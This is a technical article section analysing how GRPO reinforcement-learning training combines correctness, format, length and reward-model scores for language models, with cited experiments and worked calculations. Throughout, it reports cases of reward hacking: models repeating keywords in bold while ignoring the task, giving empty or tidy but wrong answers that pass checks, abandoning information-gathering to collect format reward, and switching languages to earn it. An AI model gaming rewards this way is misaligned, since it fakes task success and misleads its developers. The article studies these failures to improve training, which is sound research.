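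### When the main reward is a fraction

A main reward with fractional values can have the same problem even without a second component. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit requests that several people had answered. One reward they considered scored each title in a list by the fraction of those people who had named it.

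Suppose 40 people answered, and at a given position only one of the eight lists in a group has a title that anyone named. If a single person named it, that list gets a reward of 1/40 and the others get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the list an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the title. One person's vote then counts 40 times as much as it should. Code graded by the fraction of tests passed has the same problem when nearly every rollout fails nearly every test.

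This can't happen when every reward is 0 or 1. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one or seven are correct and 0.5 when four are. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that its nonzero values differ by at most a factor of 1.51.

Li, Jiang and colleagues have evidence of actual harm from only one run. In it, a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the fractional reward broke down after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from a reference model, rose from 0.6 to 47. That run did not control the length of the lists. With length control, the fractional reward worked about as well on a small Qwen model as a 0/1 reward for naming any title that someone had suggested, and dividing within groups improved both. The researchers therefore describe the amplification as a worst case.

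### The argument for subtracting the mean only

The argument against dividing by the group's standard deviation predates these experiments and was first made for training with a single reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. They called this a difficulty bias and contrasted it with whitening over a whole batch, which gives every question the same weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, which had penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones. With both changes together, they report shorter answers at similar accuracy.

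How large is the difficulty bias? *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as loudest on groups that are almost decided, such as seven answers to one. That is true of single advantages but not of a group's whole update. With 0/1 rewards, the mean-only update works out as σ² × Δs, where σ is the group's standard deviation and Δs is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely minus the same average for wrong ones. Dividing by σ leaves σ × Δs, which is the form in which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write GRPO's update. For a group of eight:

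| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer, GRPO | Same, mean only | Factor on Δs, GRPO | Same, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If Δs is about the same size throughout, evenly split groups get the largest update under both methods. A nearly decided group gets 66% of that update under GRPO and 44% under the version that only subtracts the mean. With one verifier, then, dividing by the standard deviation only moderately reweights questions. But when every answer in a group gets the same main reward and a minor reward varies, only the small constant in the denominator limits how much the division can enlarge the advantages. The argument for Dr. GRPO is therefore stronger with several rewards than with one.

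Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also lets the developers' coefficients control how much each reward counts. The style bonuses of 0 to 0.03 would give advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, and halving the coefficient would halve them. However, the size of every training step then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when one answer in the group is correct, dropping the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8 and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128, so a learning rate tuned for GRPO may be too low. A reward that varies widely within the group can also still outweigh the others, as the translation runs with Dr. GRPO showed.

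### What the division is good for

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the step size for each prompt. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the gradient changes slowly. They prove that, for a 0/1 reward, the rate at which a prompt's gradient changes is at most a constant times the reward variance, p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt. Prompts with low variance therefore tolerate larger steps, and dividing by the standard deviation makes their steps larger.

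From this they derive a bound on how quickly training converges. GRPO's bound equals the bound for training without the division multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps, so it is tighter when that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation for a prompt that the model solves 20% or 80% of the time. The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, that the gradients of different prompts don't interfere and that the optimizer has exact gradients. A tighter bound also doesn't guarantee faster training. In experiments on maths problems, dividing within each group beat both no division and division over the whole batch for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the differences were not statistically significant for a model with 7 billion.

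This defence depends on the standard deviation reflecting how hard the task is for the model. When every answer in a group gets the same main reward, the standard deviation reflects only differences in the style bonus. Wang accepts Ge and colleagues' argument for rewards whose variation is informative about the task, and claims a failure only where most of the variation comes from a minor reward.

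The strongest evidence against simply dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation comes from a tool-calling task in which Liu, Dong and colleagues scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method, using four rollouts per question. GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 4.74% to 76.33%, while GRPO without the division ended at 0%. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.18% with the division and 29.26% without. GDPO, their method that normalizes each reward component separately, reached 80.66% on format.

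They conclude that removing the division by the standard deviation can make training unstable. But the correctness reward climbed higher without the division than with it, so learning didn't break down in general. A more specific explanation, inferred here and not claimed in their paper, is that the division allows the model to learn the format from groups whose rollouts all get the same correctness score. Suppose one of the four rollouts in such a group has the right format. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 1.73, more than the 1.00 a correct answer gets when half the group scores −3 for correctness and half scores 3. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the two advantages are 0.75 and 3, so the push towards the right format is a quarter as strong as the push towards correctness.

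This explains slow learning of the format better than it explains a share of zero, since the mean-only updates still favour well-formatted answers on average. The rarity of well-formatted answers may also have contributed. At the untrained model's rate of 4.74%, only about 18% of groups of four would contain at least one, and the larger correctness updates may have removed the format before the model had trained on many examples. One test of the explanation would be to repeat the mean-only runs with a format weight of about 6, which would give both rewards the same range.

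If the explanation is right, this model learned its output format through the same mechanism that ruined the ALFWorld agents. Its minor reward was for good formatting, which is compatible with a correct tool call. The ALFWorld agents' minor reward was for predicting the next observation, and the easiest way to do that is to stop working on the task.

Some researchers add a minor reward to uniform groups on purpose. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained Qwen models only on maths problems that the untrained model had solved in eight out of eight attempts. To create reward differences that GRPO could learn from, they added a reward model's score, a grade for the quality of the reasoning, or a score for how much an answer's approach differed from the others in its group. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight benchmarks was 35.76 before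 training and 38.74 after plain GRPO, which presumably still learned from the occasional wrong answer. Adding the reward model's score gave 40.24, and adding the reasoning grade gave 38.23. The reward for different approaches gave 35.11, slightly below the score before training.

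## Adding a reward model's scores to a pass-or-fail check

A maths verifier gives the same score to a clear derivation and a muddled one that ends in the same number, and it often rejects a correct answer written in a form it can't parse. A reward model can judge clarity and give credit for those correct answers, but it also gives high scores to some wrong ones. The simplest way to combine them is to add their scores, R = w·v + s, where v is the verifier's 0 or 1, w its weight and s the reward model's score. In the four-rollout group, this sum ranked both wrong answers above both right ones.

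### How wide a spread is too wide

A wrong answer gets a higher total reward than a right one whenever its reward model score is more than w points higher. How often that happens depends on how widely the scores spread. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer beats a randomly chosen right one when w is 1 and the scores within a group are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | If the scores are unrelated to correctness | If right answers score one standard deviation higher on average |
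|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 24% | 8% |
| 5 | 44% | 20% |

If the reward model's scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest in a group of eight differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation of only 0.35 therefore makes the average gap about as large as the one point the verifier gives for a pass.

The spread of the verifier's scores also changes with the pass rate, so the balance between the two rewards shifts as the model improves. Under the same stated weights, an uncorrelated reward model with a standard deviation of 1 has about nine times the verifier's effective weight when one answer in a group of eight is right, and four times when four are right.

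The usual training loss for a reward model treats a gap of 1 between two scores as a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 5 as a 99% chance. These probabilities apply to the kinds of pairs in the training data, and they don't determine how many points a correct answer should add. The loss also keeps falling as the gaps on correctly ranked pairs widen, so two reward models trained on the same comparisons for different lengths of time can score on different scales.

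### What each scorer gets wrong

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 maths problems whose answers are hard for programs to check. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. A scorer's recall is the share of correct answers it accepts, its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

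| Scorer | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based checker with more normalization | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, accepting scores from 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, accepting scores from 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

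The best rule-based checker never accepted a wrong answer but missed almost a third of the right ones. At a low threshold, the reward model missed few right answers but accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

The last two rows also show how widely this reward model's scores vary. Of the wrong answers, 18.1% scored 7 or more, and 8.3% of the right answers scored below 1. For a wrong and a right answer drawn independently, the wrong one therefore scores more than six points higher at least 1.5% of the time. Using the paper's intermediate thresholds of 3 and 5, the chance that it scores more than two points higher is at least 6%. A verifier worth two points would still leave the wrong answer ahead in all of those pairs. But these answers come from different problems and different models, so the scores may vary less within a training group.

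Tao and colleagues also checked how well the reward model ranked answers within each group, using the rollouts from one training step. In the average group, it had a 79% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. The figure was at least 90% in 57% of the groups, but in about one group in seven it was between 40% and 60%, close to random guessing. The labels came from the verifier, so some of the reward model's apparent mistakes may be cases where the verifier had rejected a correct answer.

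### HERO's two bands

Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the reward model rank answers only within the same verdict. Tao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published it in October 2025, and Tao and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. For each prompt, HERO splits the rollouts into those that the verifier passed and those that it failed. It then rescales the reward model's scores s within each part:

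failed: r = −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

passed: r = 1 − β + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores among the rollouts with the same verdict, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For problems that are easy to verify, α and β were both 0.05, so failed answers received rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed answers received rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. For the other training sets, α and β were both 0.1.

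In the four-rollout group, leaving out the format check, A and B are correct with reward model scores of −2 and 0, and C and D are wrong with scores of 2 and 4. HERO gives them rewards of 0.95, 1.05, −0.05 and 0.05, which produce GRPO advantages of 0.90, 1.09, −1.09 and −0.90. The plain sum had given A the most negative advantage and D the most positive.

The second part of HERO multiplies all the rewards in a prompt's group by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's raw scores vary more across the prompt's rollouts. To compute the weight, HERO subtracts a running mean from the standard deviation of those scores and passes the difference through an S-shaped function. The weight's lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 2 in the main text but 0.4 and 3 in the appendix's list of settings.

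### Where the bands move the problem

If α + β is less than 1, the bands guarantee that no failed answer outscores a passed one. Within a band, min-max scaling discards the absolute size of the differences between scores. Two correct answers with scores of 5.00 and 5.01 receive 0.95 and 1.05, as they would if their scores were −10 and 30. An outlier can also make the other answers' rewards almost indistinguishable. For example, failed answers with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 30 receive −0.050, −0.047, −0.043 and 0.050.

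The widths α and β act as the weights in place of the stated ones. When a group contains both passing and failing answers, they set how much the reward model counts relative to the verifier's one point. When all the answers pass or all fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the width, and the reward model determines the whole update, as any minor reward does when the main reward is constant. Tao and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the model learns nothing from such groups with a verifier alone. Relying on the reward model in these groups is reasonable with AceMath, which was built to score maths solutions, but riskier with a reward model trained on general preferences.

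The prompt weight also depends on the arbitrary unit of the reward model's scores. With the main text's settings, a prompt whose standard deviation is one point above the running mean already gets a weight of 1.99 out of a possible 2. A more serious problem is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor shared by the whole group, so the weight should have no effect in the standard algorithm. Yet Tao and colleagues report that it raised the average on easily verified tests from 60.8 to 62.0 and the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2. Either their training code applied the weight after the division or skipped the division, or these gains are chance differences between runs.

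### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues drew three training sets from OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of maths problems. One had 2,000 problems whose generated solutions passed the verifier, another had 2,000 whose solutions failed, and the third mixed 1,000 of each. They call the second set hard to verify, but a solution can also fail because it is wrong, so the set probably includes many problems that are simply hard to solve.

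They gave two base models a short round of supervised training on the models' own correct answers, then trained them with GRPO. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on four easily verified benchmarks, then on two hard-to-verify ones, for which a GPT model compared each answer with the reference.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
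| Qwen3-4B, hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to verify | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to verify | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO is ahead in every cell, usually by two to five points. This consistency is better evidence than any single gap, because the eight seeds behind each reported average appear to be repeated samplings of test answers, not repeated training runs. In the published table, the reward-model-only runs with Qwen on hard and mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

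Training with the reward model alone could also collapse. On hard-to-verify problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and then to nearly zero. Accuracy held on easily verified problems. The results table nevertheless lists 79.6% on MATH500 for reward-model-only training on hard-to-verify problems, which must come from a checkpoint before the collapse or from another run.

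Most of HERO's advantage came from grading the failed answers. When Tao and colleagues graded only those and gave every passed answer the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard ones. This is likely in part because the failed answers include correct ones that the verifier missed. The reward model can raise their rewards above those of the wrong answers, but never above 0.05, so training still pushes them down in groups that also contain passed answers. A reward model with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than the one with 7 billion.

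### The plain sum on the same problems

In an appendix, Tao and colleagues tested simply adding the two rewards, the method HERO is meant to replace. They describe it as disruptive to training, but its results look more like those of using the verifier alone.

| Reward (Qwen3-4B, easy-to-verify training) | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
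| Sum, weight 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight 0.9 on the verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

None of the sums collapsed, and none did noticeably better than the verifier alone. If the rest of the weight went to the raw reward model scores, a wrong answer needed a reward model score 0.11 points higher than a correct answer's to get the larger total at the first setting, one point higher at the second and nine at the third. This eighty-fold change in the threshold hardly changed the results. The experiment therefore shows that the sum wasted the reward model's information, but it is little evidence of how badly a sum can go wrong.

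### What laboratories found when they tried it

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, has a paragraph headed "Do Not Use the Scores from RM", which advises against adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward. The institute's researchers trained with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and gave 10 points for a correct answer. They then added the reward model's score and repeated the runs with six different penalties for drifting from the starting model. Training with the verifier alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the score made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. But a reward model has least to add on a task like GSM8K, where nearly every answer is a single number that a program can check. The researchers chose the 10-point reward from pilot runs and did not tune it further.

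Eight months later the institute did use a reward model, for a task in which the verifier checks only part of the request. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models to obey checkable constraints, such as using a given word five times. One of these models, given a pricing problem about a flower shop and a list of required keywords, repeated the keywords in bold and ignored the problem. To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to the reward of a passing answer if its reward model score was above 7, roughly the average score, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. They did not adjust the reward of answers that earned nothing from the verifier.

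In the table, IFEval tests kinds of constraint that also occur in training, IFBench tests new ones, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier with reward model adjustment | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

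The adjustment preserved most of the general quality but lost about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. This comparison is rough because the run with the adjustment sampled 8 answers per prompt for 1,100 steps, while the paper's standard setup used 16 answers and typically 2,000 steps. The thresholded score also introduces a new weight. If each constraint is worth one point, an answer that meets two constraints and earns the one-point bonus gets 3, while one that meets all three but reads badly loses half a point and gets 2.5.

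A fixed threshold of 7 also doesn't account for some prompts drawing higher scores than others. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) instead set a separate threshold for each prompt. They work at T-Tech, a Russian company whose model handles 116 million requests a month from internal applications. Training on the verifier alone had produced minimal, empty answers that passed every check, so they penalized passing answers that scored below the average of a stronger model's answers to the same prompt. The run raised the score on a Russian version of IFEval from 0.787 to 0.827 and one chat benchmark from 92.45 to 94.88, but lowered the company's own chat benchmark from 66.00 to 64.34.

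For other skills, Tsymboi and colleagues kept the rewards separate by training three models and merging their parameters. They did this because, in trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following and tool calling together improved instruction following but worsened tool calling. Adding general chat with a reward model restored tool calling but pushed instruction following below its starting point.

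Another way to keep a learned score secondary is to rescale it within the group and give it a small weight. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B on competition maths. It converted a language model's preference scores to z-scores within groups of 16, multiplied them by 0.1, and added them to the rewards for correctness and format. Two z-scores in a group of 16 can differ by at most 5.7, so the learned score can give one answer a lead of at most 0.57 over another. If a correct answer gets one point, the learned score can never reverse the ranking set by the correctness check.

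The same mismatch occurs in image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a preference score with a 0/1 checklist of whether the picture matches the request, and reports that simply adding the two often worked poorly because the score with the higher variance dominated. With each reward normalized within its group, the combined run improved on both measures.

All of these hybrids need a second large model running throughout training, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts the extra memory and computation as a drawback.

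### Continuous scores without a reward model

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared pass-or-fail and continuous rewards on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. The pass-or-fail reward gave 1 for an exact answer plus a small format bonus. The continuous reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its own text, signs of step-by-step reasoning such as length and step words, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Two hybrids moved gradually from one reward to the other, one in each direction.

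Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 40% accuracy, compared with 28% for a continuous reward and 33% for each of the two hybrids. The continuous run quickly improved on the easy parts of its reward, such as confidence, but hardly improved in correctness. Its average reward was 0.589, compared with 0.287 for the pass-or-fail run, which solved more problems.

These results come from one random seed, 200 training steps and 100 test problems. With so few problems, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly five points, so the seven-point gap between pass-or-fail and the hybrids could be due to chance. Sahoo claims in the abstract that hybrids improve convergence and stability, but the reported figures don't support this: one hybrid was more stable than the pass-or-fail run and the other was less stable. All the accuracies are also low for this benchmark, on which the 8-billion-parameter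 Tülu 3 model scored 87.6%. Because Sahoo built the continuous part by hand, the study tests only crude proxies for quality and doesn't show how a learned reward model would have done.

### One better scorer instead of two

If the verifier's main fault is that it rejects correct answers, developers can improve the verifier instead of adding a reward model's scores to it. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across many subjects, 45.4% of questions did. Their reward is the probability that a language model, shown the reference answer, judges the response correct. This probability is between 0 and 1, so it is already on the verifier's scale.

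A continuous score can do worse than a pass-or-fail one, though. When Su and colleagues made a rule-based reward continuous by measuring word overlap with the reference answer, accuracy on their maths questions was 41.7%, compared with 57.2% for the pass-or-fail rule and 43.4% for the untrained model.

HERO's lead also narrows when the verifier is a good model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier, Tao and colleagues got 58.0 on easy tests and 63.3 on hard ones after mixed training, compared with HERO's 58.8 and 64.1. After training on easily verified problems, HERO led by about four points on both. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. The paper compared 13 verifiers, one of which, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached 95% agreement on a test set of 168 cases.

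*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a method that uses no separate checker. The reward is the average probability that the model being trained assigns to the words of the reference answer after its own reasoning. On general questions, this reward was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time, based on human labels, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. The reward is still too low for correct paraphrases.

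## Format and length rewards that are quickly maxed out

A reward model's scores can outweigh a verifier's because they spread more widely. A format check can determine most of the early updates even when it has the same range as a correctness check, with both giving rewards of 0 or 1, because models usually learn to put an answer in the right place long before they learn to answer correctly.

### Why the easier reward moves first

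Let p be the chance that a rollout earns a 0/1 reward. Suppose that training changes p through a single parameter θ, the log-odds of earning the reward, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The average reward is then p itself, and its gradient is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The gradient, p(1 − p), is also the variance of a 0/1 reward that a fraction p of rollouts earn. It peaks at 0.25 when half the rollouts earn the reward and falls towards zero when nearly all or almost none do. If half of a model's answers have the right format and 2% are correct, the gradient is 0.25 for format and 0.0196 for correctness, so with equal stated weights the format gradient is about 13 times larger. Once 99% of the answers have the right format, the format gradient falls to 0.0099, about half the initial gradient for correctness.

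The table shows both rates over training time, assuming each log-odds rises at a speed equal to its own gradient. Training time is the number of steps times the step size.

| Training time | Format rate | Format gradient | Correctness rate | Correctness gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2% | 0.020 |
| 13 | 90% | 0.09 | 2.7% | 0.026 |
| 57 | 98% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.25 |

The format reward dominates early in training, then stops dominating on its own. If the reward's stated weight is lowered to 0.1, the format rate still reaches 90% but takes ten times as long.

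GRPO adds a delay because it divides the gradients from both rewards by the standard deviation of their sum. In a large group, this standard deviation is about 0.52 at the start, compared with 0.14 for the correctness reward alone. The format reward therefore makes the gradient towards correct answers 3.7 times weaker, and the gradient recovers only as the format rate approaches 100%.

If the two rewards did not interact, the delay would be the only harm. The lasting harm comes from whatever else changes while the model learns the format. Suppose the model can learn to produce a clean template fastest by reasoning less, and its chance of a correct answer falls from 2% to 0.5%. The share of groups of eight with at least one correct answer then drops from 15% to 4%, and reaching 50% correctness takes 3.7 times as long.

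If the chance of a correct answer is zero, the correctness reward does not rise at all. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph search task on which the starting model never produced a correct answer. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed to get training started, but adding easier problems to the training set worked with no change to the algorithm. Easier problems raise the starting success rate, p in the formula. A success rate of 20% gives a gradient of 0.16, which is not far below format's 0.25.

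### A length reward that was full within 100 steps

In their maths experiments with GDPO, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reached a full length score within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO. Its correctness score dropped as the length score rose. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to decline after about 400 steps.

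The longest answer in each batch also grew sharply under GRPO after step 400, while the average length score stayed close to 1. A high average can therefore hide a growing problem among the few answers that still break the limit.

The cost was largest on AIME, a difficult maths competition. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
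|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

On the other four benchmarks, accuracy either rose or fell by less than a point. The untrained models wrote their longest answers on AIME problems, so the limit removed the most reasoning there. The table compares trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on correctness alone. The maths results also appear to come from one training run per setting.

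The p(1 − p) formula alone does not explain these runs. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed within the length limit on 8.5% of its AIME answers and got 29.8% right, which gives gradients of 0.08 for length and 0.21 for correctness. On MATH, an easier benchmark, the gradients would be 0.23 for length and 0.13 for correctness. The rates on the training problems may have differed, but neither benchmark suggests a thirteenfold gap. Length was probably easier to learn because a real model's answers share parameters, whereas the formula gives each reward its own. The model can earn the length point on every prompt by learning to stop sooner, but each problem needs its own correct solution.

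Liu and colleagues then tried to make correctness the priority again by lowering the weight on length, using the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong AIME answers, which changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards, which only a small enough weight can offset.

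The plain sum also allows a more specific calculation. Suppose a model can solve a problem with long reasoning, which is correct with probability q_long, or with short reasoning, which is correct with probability q_short and also earns the length weight w. Long reasoning earns more only if

q_long − q_short > w

If the length reward has a weight of 1, exceeding the length limit can never raise the expected total reward. At 0.5, long reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. GRPO training removed nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's overlong AIME answers, and average accuracy fell by only 5.2 points, so problems with a gain above 50 points were probably rare. Lowering the weight to values as low as 0.5 would then have left the best policy almost unchanged. This calculation doesn't apply directly to GDPO, which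 weights normalized scores. With both methods, the length constraint loosened more when Liu and colleagues gave the length point only for correct answers than when they lowered its weight.

A length reward given only for correct answers may still reduce accuracy. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in rounds and summarize its progress after each one. They multiplied the correctness reward by an efficiency score that falls from 1 for one round to 0.36 for five. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reduced average output from 20,000 to 10,700 tokens and average accuracy on four benchmarks from 54.0% to 50.6%. The model scored 44.1% before reinforcement learning, so the length reward removed part of the accuracy gain.

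Some developers set a minimum length as well as a maximum. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) gave its chart-reading models one point each for format, a correct answer and a length between two thresholds. The lower threshold removes the incentive to guess in a handful of tokens. *Chart-RVR* also divided a group's advantages by the group's standard deviation only when that was greater than 1, so a group in which only the format varies cannot produce inflated advantages.

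### An agent that stopped looking

A model can also earn an easy reward by learning to stop gathering information. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames. It can then request more frames from a chosen stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. When they included a format reward, the model's use of actions fell rapidly early in training.

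Their explanation is that a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward makes guessing the safe choice. Even a random answer earns the format reward if the model gives it immediately in the right template, whereas every action risks a format error, which would reduce the reward to zero.

Their own scores give an idea of how strong this incentive is. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, the untrained model answered 27.8% of questions correctly, and the trained model, which used actions, answered 56.1%. If we treat these as the success rates of guessing and acting, and assume that guesses are always well formed, then a guess earns 1.278 points on average, with one point each for format and accuracy. A sequence of actions earns 1.561 points on average if it is well formed and nothing otherwise, so acting earns more than guessing only if at least 82% of the sequences are well formed. With the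 accuracy reward alone, 50% is enough. Both thresholds would be higher early in training, when actions help less.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. Their system still enforces the format, since an invalid action ends the attempt and forfeits the accuracy reward, but a well-formed guess now earns a reward only if it is correct. Their evidence that the format reward was harmful is one set of training curves from small-scale experiments on a single dataset.

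They ran into a similar problem when they instead tried to encourage actions. When they gave a bonus for any action, whatever the final answer, the model repeated the same simple call in a loop, and its reasoning collapsed into repetitive text. A bonus that grew with the number of turns also destabilized training, even when only correct answers could earn it. The model took more and more turns, and its reasoning degenerated into meaningless statements.

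### Perfect format and no correct answers

In the extreme case, the format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at zero. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes this as the failure behind the most frequent reports in online discussions. According to Verma, the model can't solve the problems yet but can put a number in a box, so it learns to produce confident, tidy, wrong answers. The book's curves illustrate the mechanism and don't come from a named run. Verma recommends rewarding format only when the answer is also correct.

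Broken reward code can produce the same curves. The code may fail to extract the answer, or responses may hit the length cap before reaching one. In either case accuracy is zero regardless of what the model has learned, and the format score can still rise if its check doesn't depend on the missing part. An accuracy of exactly zero, even on easy problems, is therefore a reason to suspect the code first. Verma's first run on Countdown, a number puzzle, failed because every rollout was cut off. With a higher cap, the reward climbed to 2.96 by the third version. When a reward stays flat, Verma advises checking three things before changing the algorithm: whether the rollouts finish, whether the code extracts an answer, and whether scores vary within groups.

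### Format rewards from DeepSeek-R1 to 2026

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning on a base model, a model that has learned only to continue text. It used one reward for accuracy and one for format, and many later projects copied the pair. *DeepSeek-R1* weights the two equally, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that the original implementation gave the format reward a coefficient of 0.1, small enough not to dominate. If half of a model's answers are in the right format and 2% are correct, the format reward pulls 13 times as hard as the accuracy reward with a coefficient of 1, and 1.3 times as hard with a coefficient of 0.1.

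The relative weight of a copied format reward also depends on the rewards it is combined with. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives one point for following R1-Zero's format on every task. Tasks with a checkable answer also get 0 or 1 for correctness, while open-ended tasks get a score between −5 and 5 from a reward model. The format point equals the full range of the correctness reward on a maths problem and a tenth of the reward model's range on an open-ended question.

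*Logic-RL* (2025) trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reused this set-up and reports that the reward had one part for the format and one for the answer, and that training started from models that could already follow instructions. *Logic-RL* includes a solution in which the model switched languages while reasoning but kept the final answer in English, "presumably to gain a format reward".

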